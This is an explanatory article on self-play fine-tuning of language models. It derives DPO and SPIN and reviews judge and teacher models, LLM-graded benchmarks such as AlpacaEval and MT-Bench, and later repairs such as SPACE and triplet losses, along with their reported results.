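# Self-play fine-tuning of language models with a stronger critic model

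## Fine-tuning, preference data and the training loop

Self-play fine-tuning is a family of methods for improving a language model using its own answers. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, sample several answers to each of many prompts, determine which answers are better, and adjust the model to make the better ones more likely. They then repeat the process with new answers from the adjusted model. The name comes from game-playing programs that learned by playing against copies of themselves.

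The answers a model generates in self-play are not labelled by quality, so in many of these methods a second, more capable model judges which is better. Sometimes the second model also contributes answers of its own. This makes the results hard to interpret, because a small model that scores close to a large one may have learned to copy it rather than improved on its own. The model being trained is the *student*. A *judge* is a model that scores answers or picks the better of two, and a *critic* is a judge that gives more than a score or a preference, such as a written critique. A *teacher* is a more capable model that contributes its own answers to the training. One model often fills several of these roles.

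### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model reads a prompt $x$ and writes an answer $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole answer of $m$ tokens is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}).$$

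For a prompt $x$, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. Researchers call this distribution the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, and write it $\pi$. Two draws for the same prompt usually give different answers, one often better than the other, and self-play fine-tuning relies on these differences in quality. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny for any answer of normal length, so the formulas use the logarithm. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of about 0.67, has a log-probability of about −40.

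Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step after a model's initial training on raw text. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce them. In the notation of Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, slightly simplified, the model minimises

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

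which reaches its minimum when the model's distribution matches that of the example answers. This is imitation, pure and simple. Every example counts as right, and nothing in the loss can express that one answer beats another. People, on the other hand, often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. Their method is the engine of most of the training loops that came after it.

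### From preferences to a loss

The training data consists of *preference pairs*. Each pair has a prompt and two answers, one preferred ($y_w$, for winner) and one rejected ($y_l$, for loser). In the standard method, the SFT model writes both answers and a human labeller chooses between them.

To turn choices into mathematics one needs a model of how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the *reward*, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference between two scores:

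$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 about 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and the derivation below turns on this fact. (A single score per answer also rules out circular preferences, A over B over C over A, which is why some later methods drop the model.)

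Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older route, fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the student to earn high reward without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

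Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the student assigns more probability to answers that the reference rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without a penalty the student tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Because the reward depends on text sampled from the student, developers cannot directly apply ordinary gradient descent. They instead use reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which require a lot of computation and are often unstable.

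Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation takes four steps.

1. *Solve the objective exactly.* Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\big]$ for each prompt. Now define
$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$
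The quantity to minimise then equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is zero only between identical distributions, the best policy is $\pi^*$.
2. *Turn the formula round.* Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$.
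3. *Substitute into Bradley-Terry.* Only the difference between two rewards matters there, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both answers. It cancels.
4. *Fit the student to the labels.* Put the student $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its trainable parameters, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximise the likelihood of the observed choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

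No reward model remains, and the KL penalty survives only through the presence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes. The quantity $\hat r(x,y)$ acts as an implicit reward: it measures how much more likely the student has become to give an answer than the reference was. For one pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

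Each gradient descent step pushes the likelihood of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, and scales both changes by the same weight. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the rejected answer far above the preferred one, and close to 0 when they favor the preferred answer by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

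In an invented example with $\beta=0.1$, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, so before training the student is more likely to write the rejected answer.

| State of the student | Log-probability, preferred / rejected | Change from reference | Gap in implicit reward | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −40 / −38 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
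| Moved the wrong way | −43 / −35 | −3 / +3 | −0.6 | 1.037 | 0.65 |
| Moved the right way | −35 / −43 | +5 / −5 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| Both answers less likely | −45 / −53 | −5 / −15 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.27 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although in the last one the student has become about 150 times less likely to write the answer that the labeller preferred. This is possible because DPO constrains only the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. The two answers share words and the student uses the same parameters for both, so making the rejected answer less likely can also make the preferred one less likely. With one fixed label per pair, the loss keeps falling as long as the gap keeps widening, so where the student ends up depends on the learning rate and the number of passes over the data.

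DPO did well in its first tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, GPT-4 compared each method's summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons, and PPO won 57% at its best setting. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

### Whose answers, and how fresh

The loss can be used with any pair of answers, regardless of who wrote them. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three training regimes. *Offline* training uses a fixed dataset and never samples answers from the current student. *Purely on-policy* training samples answers from the latest student, updates it on them immediately, and never reuses them. *Batched on-policy* training falls between the two. The student answers a full dataset of prompts, then trains on the results for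 many steps, perhaps over several passes, before generating new answers. The batches may also include data from other sources. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that it is stretching the term, since its own batches include a teacher's answers.

DPO in its original form is offline. In principle the reference policy writes the pairs, but developers usually want to reuse public datasets that another model wrote. Rafailov and colleagues did this for dialogue, using 170,000 conversations from a large model they could not identify. To reduce the mismatch, they first fine-tuned their reference policy on the preferred answers. Labels on another model's answers may cover mistakes the student would never make and miss the ones it does make. Even pairs that fit the student at the start fit it less well as training changes what it writes. Fresh samples from the student address both problems, but developers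 must generate and label new answers each time.

The batched version gives the loop that most self-play methods share. Write $\pi_t$ for the student at the start of iteration $t$.

1. *Sample.* Draw $K$ answers from $\pi_t$ for each prompt in this iteration's batch.
2. *Label.* Score the answers, or compare them two at a time.
3. *Build pairs.* Choose which answers to set against each other, for instance the best against the worst, or only those whose scores lie well apart.
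4. *Update.* Train on the pairs with DPO or a relative of it, which gives $\pi_{t+1}$.
5. *Repeat* from $\pi_{t+1}$, usually with new prompts.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) worked at a typical scale in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. They split a public dataset of roughly 64,000 prompts into three parts, one per iteration, sampled five answers per prompt from the student, and trained for a single pass per iteration to limit overfitting.

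Each step involves a choice, and the easiest to overlook is the reference policy in step 4. Some versions keep the original model as the reference throughout. Others reset it to $\pi_t$ at every iteration, so the penalty applies only to how far the student has moved since the last round. The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how much this weakens the penalty. If the scores stayed the same and every update were exact, $T$ iterations would multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ a total of $T$ times, the same as a single iteration with a penalty of $\beta/T$. For example, three rounds with a penalty of 0.1 would allow as much drift as one round with a penalty of about 0.033.

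### Self-play without a referee

Chen and colleagues trace self-play back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, and to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The analogy holds in one respect: the opponent improves along with the player, so the comparison stays demanding. In language models, the opponent is the student's earlier version or its other answers to the same prompt. Rosset and colleagues use "self-play" to mean only training on outputs sampled from the current policy.

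The analogy with Go fails when it comes to deciding the winner. The rules of Go determine the winner correctly at every level of play, so a program can surpass every human player without anyone's advice. No such rules determine which of two answers to "explain inflation to a ten-year-old" is better. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or the final number in a sum. For open-ended questions without a reference answer, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes rule-based graders as extremely hard to write and measures of word overlap with a prewritten answer as ineffective.

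Step 2 of the loop needs a source of judgement from outside the self-play game. People can provide it, but they are slow and must be paid. It can also come from a reward model, the student itself under a grading prompt, or a more capable language model. SPIN (Chen et al.) needs no separate judge because it treats the answers in its fine-tuning dataset as better than anything the student writes. Whatever the source, its errors go into the labels, and the student trains on them as if they were correct.

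### Two senses of "stronger"

Papers often call the outside model "stronger" without saying whether it writes better answers than the student, judges answers more accurately, or both. The two abilities tend to occur together, but a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded two answers to an elementary maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately, because the wrong answers it was shown misled it. Over ten maths questions, each with the two answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 judgements. Telling it to reason step by step cut that to 6, and supplying a reference solution cut it to 3. Ten questions is a very small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so its skill at writing answers cannot explain the difference between 14 and 3.

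Judging ability therefore has to be tested separately. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this by keeping the grading prompt fixed and changing the model that does the grading, so that a change in the score reflects the model's judging.

The distinction matters because a stronger judge and a stronger writer affect different parts of the loop. The judge acts in step 2, scoring answers that the student has already written. In the formula for $\pi^*$, these scores multiply probabilities that the reference policy already assigns, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero however high its score. In real training, raising the probability of one answer also raises that of similar answers, but a judge on its own can only select. A stronger writer adds answers that the student might not have produced in a thousand tries, and when such an answer is the preferred one in a pair, the update involves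 a good deal of imitation. Rosset and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs, and Tsai and colleagues did the same with GPT-4o in their main runs. If such a student improves, we cannot tell from the headline result alone which kind of help caused the improvement.

### How researchers keep score

Progress in this literature mostly means progress on two benchmarks, and on both of them a language model does the grading.

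AlpacaEval 2.0 consists of 805 instructions typical of what users typed into an early chatbot demonstration. The tested model and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. GPT-4 Turbo also grades the answers, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the *win rate*. A win rate of 50% means the tested model is level with the baseline by GPT-4 Turbo's grading.

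Graders like long answers, and the raw win rate rewards them generously. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to give as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their remedy is a regression that predicts the grader's choice on instruction $x$ from three terms:

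$$P(\text{win}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\!\big(\Delta\text{len}/s\big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

The subscripts $m$ and $b$ stand for the tested model and the baseline, $\Delta\text{len}$ is the difference in length between their answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The *length-controlled win rate* is the fitted regression's average prediction over all 805 instructions with the length term set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. On this measure, the range from concise to verbose narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. A GPT-4 version from June 2023, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from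 15.8% to 30.2%.

MT-Bench is smaller and tests slightly longer conversations. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, maths and coding, each with a follow-up that builds on the first turn. GPT-4 usually grades the answers, and papers tend to report its average mark out of ten. In the same study, GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

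Researchers check how well these scores track human preferences by comparing them with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. Dubois and colleagues found that length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. LMSYS (2024), the group behind the Arena, found a correlation of only 0.91 for both AlpacaEval and MT-Bench on 20 leading models, where the differences are smaller. LMSYS, which was presenting a rival benchmark at the time, also found that MT-Bench could separate only 22.6% of model pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. A gain of a few tenths on MT-Bench is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself.

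These correlations are specific to the grader and baseline used. The wording of the grading prompt can also change the result. In the summarisation tests of Rafailov and colleagues, DPO's win rate over PPO was 47% under a simple prompt and 54% under one that also asked about concision, while human raters gave 58%. Tsai and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the grader and with GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 as the opponents, and they warn that their figures are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. In the documentation for *alpaca eval*, its developers at Tatsu Lab caution that automatic graders may favour style over factual accuracy.

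## Self-play without a judge: the model against its earlier version

The simplest way to run the loop without a judge is to fix the outcome of every comparison in advance. Chen and colleagues' Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN) does this with the student's SFT dataset. For each prompt, it marks the dataset answer as preferred and a new answer from the student as rejected.

The motive for self-play is that more SFT on the same data helps little, even though the student's answers remain visibly worse than the ones it trained on. One of the paper's examples is a question about how commuters travel in Southampton. The dataset answer begins with a disclaimer about lacking current data and then mentions buses, trains and taxis. After SFT, the student answers that 55% of commuters drive, 23% take public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk, figures it has probably made up. SFT only trains the student to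 imitate the dataset answers, so it never directly penalises an answer like this.

### Two players, one loss

Chen and colleagues derive their loss from a game between two players. The *main player* is a scoring function $f(x,y)$ that should give high values to dataset answers and low values to the student's answers. The *opponent* is the student from the previous iteration, $\pi_t$, which should write answers that score like dataset answers. The game resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data, except that both players are the same language model at different iterations.

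1. *Train the main player.* Draw $y$ from the distribution of dataset answers, $p_{\text{data}}$, and $y'$ from $\pi_t$. Choose $f$ to minimise
$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big)\big],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z}).$$
The loss is small when the dataset answer outscores the student's by a wide margin. Maximising the raw difference would be simpler, but that difference has no upper limit, and training would push the scores of the student's answers towards minus infinity. The logistic loss flattens out instead.
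2. *Update the opponent.* The next opponent should score as high as possible under the new $f$ without moving far from the current one:
$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[f(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$
This is the RLHF objective again, with $f$ as the reward and $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so the solution has the same form: $\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{f(x,y)/\lambda}$.
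3. *Merge the two steps.* Turning that formula round gives the score under which a given policy $\pi_\theta$ is the best opponent: $f(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$, up to a constant that cancels. If the main player may use only scores of this form, finding the best score also finds the next opponent, and step 2 needs no training of its own.

What remains is one loss in the student's own probabilities:

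$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Since $\ell(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$, this is the DPO loss with different contents.

| Term | DPO | SPIN |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | The one a labeller chose | The dataset answer |
| Rejected answer | The one the labeller turned down | A fresh sample from $\pi_t$ |
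| Reference policy | The SFT model | $\pi_t$, reset at every iteration |
| Strength of the penalty | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ |
| Loss function | Logistic, as Bradley-Terry requires | Any decreasing convex function, in practice logistic |
| Target of the fit | The labellers' choices | The distribution of dataset answers |

Chen and colleagues insist that SPIN and DPO are fundamentally different. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (Alami, Abubaker and colleagues, 2024) describes SPIN as DPO in a loop. That is right about the computation, but the labels differ. A DPO label gives information about which answer is better, whereas a SPIN label records only which answer came from the dataset and which came from the student. SPIN therefore treats the dataset answer as the winner even if it contains a mistake or the student's answer is excellent.

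### Where the training stops

Two theorems describe what this loss does under ideal conditions. By the first, a student that already matches the data stays where it is. If $\pi_t=p_{\text{data}}$, each pair of answers turns up as often in one order as in the other. Because $\ell$ is convex, favouring one answer then raises the loss in one order at least as much as it lowers it in the other, so $\pi_t$ is the minimum for every $\lambda$. If the distributions differ, the student can still improve for some $\lambda$, because $\pi_t$ is not the minimum there. Chen and colleagues conclude that training stops only when the student matches the data. Their proof that a student which doesn't match can still improve covers only small enough values of $\lambda$, and it assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the data distribution exactly.

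The second theorem gives the size of each step. Take any two answers $a$ and $b$. The pair with $a$ from the dataset and $b$ from the student has probability $p_{\text{data}}(a)\,\pi_t(b)$, and the reverse pair has probability $p_{\text{data}}(b)\,\pi_t(a)$. The logistic loss is lowest when the difference in score equals the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers, so the best score is $f=\log(p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant. Putting this into the opponent's formula gives

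$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Answers that the student gives too rarely gain probability, and answers that it gives too often lose it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The student gives them with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the dataset has them at (0.2, 0.8), and $\lambda=2$. The new probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}$, which are equal, so the first step gives (0.5, 0.5). The second gives (0.33, 0.67) and the third gives (0.26, 0.74). Each step halves the gap in log-odds between the student and the data.

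In general, an exact step multiplies that distance by $1-1/\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, the distance falls to zero in one step. Below 1 the student overshoots, and below 0.5 each overshoot is larger than the last. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1 in all iterations but the last. An exact step at that value would multiply the distance by −9, and in the example it would cut the first answer's probability from 0.8 to about 4 in a trillion. This did not happen in their training because two passes over the data at a low learning rate stop far short of the exact minimum. The theorems describe where an ideal version of SPIN would end up, but how far a real student moves in each iteration depends mostly on the optimiser's settings.

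### The original experiment

The student was Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face had made from Mistral-7B by SFT on UltraChat200k, a collection of about 200,000 chatbot conversations. Chen and colleagues drew 50,000 prompts from the same collection, used only the opening exchange of each conversation, and ran four iterations of two passes each. From the second iteration on, the student trained on 100,000 pairs, half of them new and half from the previous iteration. The main measure was the average score on the six tests of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which cover science questions, common sense, general knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and school maths (GSM8K). A program marks these tests against an answer key, so a grader's preference for long answers cannot affect the score.

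| Student | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 | 5.94 |
| SPIN, first iteration | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 | 6.46 |
| SPIN, second iteration | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 | 6.65 |
| SPIN, third iteration | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 | 6.78 |
| SPIN, fourth iteration | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 | – |
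| DPO instead of SPIN | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 | – |
| SPIN, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 | – |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for more than three quarters of the gain, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is roughly what one would expect if the student learned to use its existing knowledge better but acquired little that was new.

The gains shrink from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the student was reaching its limit, which may be right, but they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two iterations and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5 for the last one. Either change would make the steps smaller even if the student were far from its limit.

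The DPO model in the table started from the same SFT checkpoint and trained on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4. SPIN, which used no preference labels, was half a point behind it after one iteration and ahead after two. Half of SPIN's final lead comes from GSM8K. The comparison is not quite even, since DPO had one round on stored pairs and SPIN had four rounds with fresh answers. When Chen and colleagues then ran DPO on the final SPIN model, the average rose again and TruthfulQA went up by five points, so the GPT-4-labelled pairs added something that the dataset answers had not.

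They also checked whether the iterations matter or only the amount of training. One more epoch of ordinary SFT lowered the leaderboard average to 57.23. Extra passes over the first iteration's pairs helped for about two epochs, then levelled off below what a second iteration reached. A likely reason is that the stored pairs no longer match the student's answers as it changes. Generating new answers takes less time than training on them. On eight GPUs, each iteration took 1.45 hours of generation and between 4.3 and 8.6 hours of training.

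### Who wrote the targets

Chen and colleagues call the dataset answers human, and they present SPIN as a way to improve without feedback from people or from stronger models. Yet the section that describes their data notes that the UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's Turbo models. A more capable model was present all along. It judged nothing, but it wrote every preferred answer, which makes it a teacher. SPIN as tested is imitation of a teacher with the student's own answers as counterexamples. (Rosset and colleagues later made the arrangement explicit in SPIN-style runs with a GPT-4-class teacher.)

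The student's wording shows that it is imitating the teacher. One prompt asks about economic growth in the English town of Horsham, and the teacher's answer in the dataset is a stock chatbot reply that it has no access to the latest data and that the user should consult official statistics. After SFT, the student refers to "the given material", although the prompt contains none. By the third SPIN iteration, it opens with the teacher's disclaimer almost word for word, but without yet adopting its caution, and then quotes a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a 2019 PwC report.

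Imitation also limits how good the student can become. The loss has its minimum at $p_{\text{data}}$, so a perfectly trained student would write answers exactly as good as those in the dataset. If it wrote a better one, SPIN would mark that answer as rejected. SFT has the same optimum, so any advantage SPIN has over SFT must come from getting closer to the target with limited training. Unlike the opponent in Go, SPIN's opponent improves only towards a fixed set of answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest overcoming it with a target that changes during training.

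### Trouble near the target

In the original experiment, the average never fell from one iteration to the next, but later reruns were less steady. In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran five iterations of SPIN from Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat examples. The average over ten tests started at 48.42, dipped to 47.82 after the second iteration, peaked at 49.33 after the third, and fell to 48.57 after the fifth. The smaller steps at the end of Chen and colleagues' original run may partly explain why their average never fell.

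Wang and colleagues blame the SPIN loss. If the student's answer is the same as the dataset's, the two halves of the loss cancel, so it equals $\log 2$ for any parameters. Every student is then optimal, and nothing in the loss keeps the parameters where they are. This is correct for identical answers. But a student whose distribution matches the data's still writes answers that differ from those in the dataset, and the first theorem shows that in this case leaving the student unchanged minimizes the loss on average.

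The average doesn't show a practical problem, though. When the student is close to the target, either answer in a pair is almost equally likely to have come from the dataset, but each pair has a fixed label and the student trains on it more than once. The student can learn little from these labels except accidents of the sample.

Another weakness of SPIN comes from DPO, which constrains only the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Wang and colleagues tracked the implicit rewards during SPIN training and found that the reward of the dataset answers fell, meaning that the student became less likely to write the answers it was supposed to imitate. The gap widened only because the reward of the student's own answers fell faster.

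### Holding on to earlier models

The earliest of the repairs keeps the SPIN loss and steadies what goes into it. Plain SPIN resets the reference policy at every iteration, so nothing ties the student to its starting point. Alami and colleagues add a second KL penalty that does. With a share $\alpha$ of the penalty measured from the previous student and the rest from the original model, the sum works out to a single penalty measured from a blend of the two,

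$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\,\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1-\alpha},$$

which takes the place of $\pi_t$ as the reference in the loss. The blend also moves the stopping point. In the two-answer example, with $\lambda=2$ and $\alpha=0.95$, exact steps would settle at about (0.24, 0.76), a little short of the data. Alami and colleagues used 0.95 in their reported runs because the student hardly improved on its starting point with values below 0.8.

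They also change the opponent, taking rejected answers from several earlier students instead of only the latest. At the extreme, a version called fictitious play draws equally on all of them. The official SPIN code already samples from the two most recent students, which made a difference on Gemma-2B, a model of 2 billion parameters. Sampling from the two latest students raised the leaderboard average from 46.65 after the first iteration to 47.60 after the third. With answers from the latest student alone, the average rose only from 46.63 to 46.69.

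The evidence for the extra penalty is thinner. Alami and colleagues compare it with plain SPIN only in charts of MT-Bench scores by category, where it appears to help in the humanities and sciences.

### Scoring each answer on its own

SPACE replaces the comparison with a classification, a technique that statisticians know as noise-contrastive estimation. The student sees one answer at a time and has to tell whether it came from the dataset or from the previous student. Write $r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}$ for the change in an answer's log-probability. With equal numbers of dataset and student answers the loss is

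$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(y)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-r(y')\big)\big].$$

The first term falls only if the dataset answer becomes more likely, and the second only if the student's old answer becomes less likely. In the previous section's invented example, a student that became more likely to write the preferred answer (+5) and less likely to write the rejected one (−5) had the same DPO loss, 0.313, as a student that became less likely to write either (−5 and −15). Under the SPACE loss, the first student's loss is 0.01 and the second's is 5.01. If the two answers are identical, the loss is lowest at $r=0$, so the student doesn't change. Wang and colleagues prove that the exact minimum is $p_{\text{data}}$ wherever the student starts, and that a student that reaches it stays there.

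From the same starting score of 48.42, SPACE improved at every iteration and reached 52.43, about three points above SPIN's best of 49.33. Both methods used the same kind and number of dataset answers, so those answers were not what limited SPIN to that score. Roughly half of SPACE's gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum length. Two variants of SPIN with other gap-based losses did no better than SPIN, peaking at 48.54 and 49.36, which supports the diagnosis that the gap is at fault. Generating three or seven student answers per dataset answer raised the score after the first iteration by about a point, but the advantage was gone by the third, and training took two to four times as long.

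### Adding the first model's answers

The triplet method comes from much the same team: Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, give the student a third answer to each prompt, $y_0$, which the original model wrote before self-play began. With their default settings the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big)+0.1\;\ell\big(\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_0\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

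The first term ranks the dataset answer above the latest student's. The second ranks the latest student's answer above the original model's. Because the original model never changes, the second pair of answers still differs when the first pair is nearly the same.

The method also removes the reference policy. SPIN's reward measures how much an answer's probability has changed since the last iteration, so an answer can have a higher reward than the one it is paired with and still be less likely. This was true of the dataset answer in nearly half of the training pairs during SPIN's second iteration. Without a reference policy, the answer with the higher reward is always the more likely one.

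Dropping the reference has a drawback that the paper does not discuss. By the reasoning behind SPIN's second theorem, the first term alone has its exact minimum at $\pi\propto p_{\text{data}}/\pi_t$. For a student that already matches the data, this is the uniform distribution over all possible answers, including gibberish. The second term only partly counteracts this. In the two-answer example, a student that had reached (0.2, 0.8) would move to about (0.42, 0.58). In theory, SPIN and SPACE stay at the target once they reach it, but the triplet method does not, so the case for it is empirical. As with SPIN's small $\lambda$, short training at a low learning rate presumably prevents the worst of this drift.

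| Experiment (average of ten tests) | Start | SPIN, best / last | Repaired method, last | SFT on 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 49.33 / 48.57 | 52.43 | – |
| Triplets, Zephyr-7B | 38.56 | 41.14 / 40.62 | 43.47 | 42.01 |
| Triplets, Mistral-7B | 42.51 | 42.60 / 42.32 | 45.02 | 44.17 |

The two papers use different sets of tests, so only figures within a row are comparable. On Zephyr-7B, the triplet method's score rose at every iteration. Without the second term, it ended at 41.79 instead of 43.47, so the original model's answers added about 1.7 points. Almost 90% of the total gain came from GSM8K and IFEval, and the other eight tests rose by less than one point on average.

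When two summaries of a conversation share most of their words, most of the loss falls on text that the student already gets right. In *DRIFT*, Liao, Song and Lu address this narrower problem by removing the longest sequence of words that both answers contain in the same order and training on the rest. They report improvements of up to 16% on a dialogue summarization benchmark.

### How solid the comparisons are

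The SFT results in the triplet paper are hard to reconcile with the original case for SPIN. Chen and colleagues found that another epoch of SFT made Zephyr-7B slightly worse, with its GSM8K score falling from 26.76 to 25.85. Wang and colleagues ran SFT on the same model with the same UltraChat collection, and its GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 42.25, with a higher overall average than SPIN ever reached. Even when they limited SFT to the 50,000 examples that SPIN used, it scored 40.65, half a point below SPIN's best iteration. Whether SPIN beats more SFT seems to depend a good deal on how carefully researchers run the SFT.

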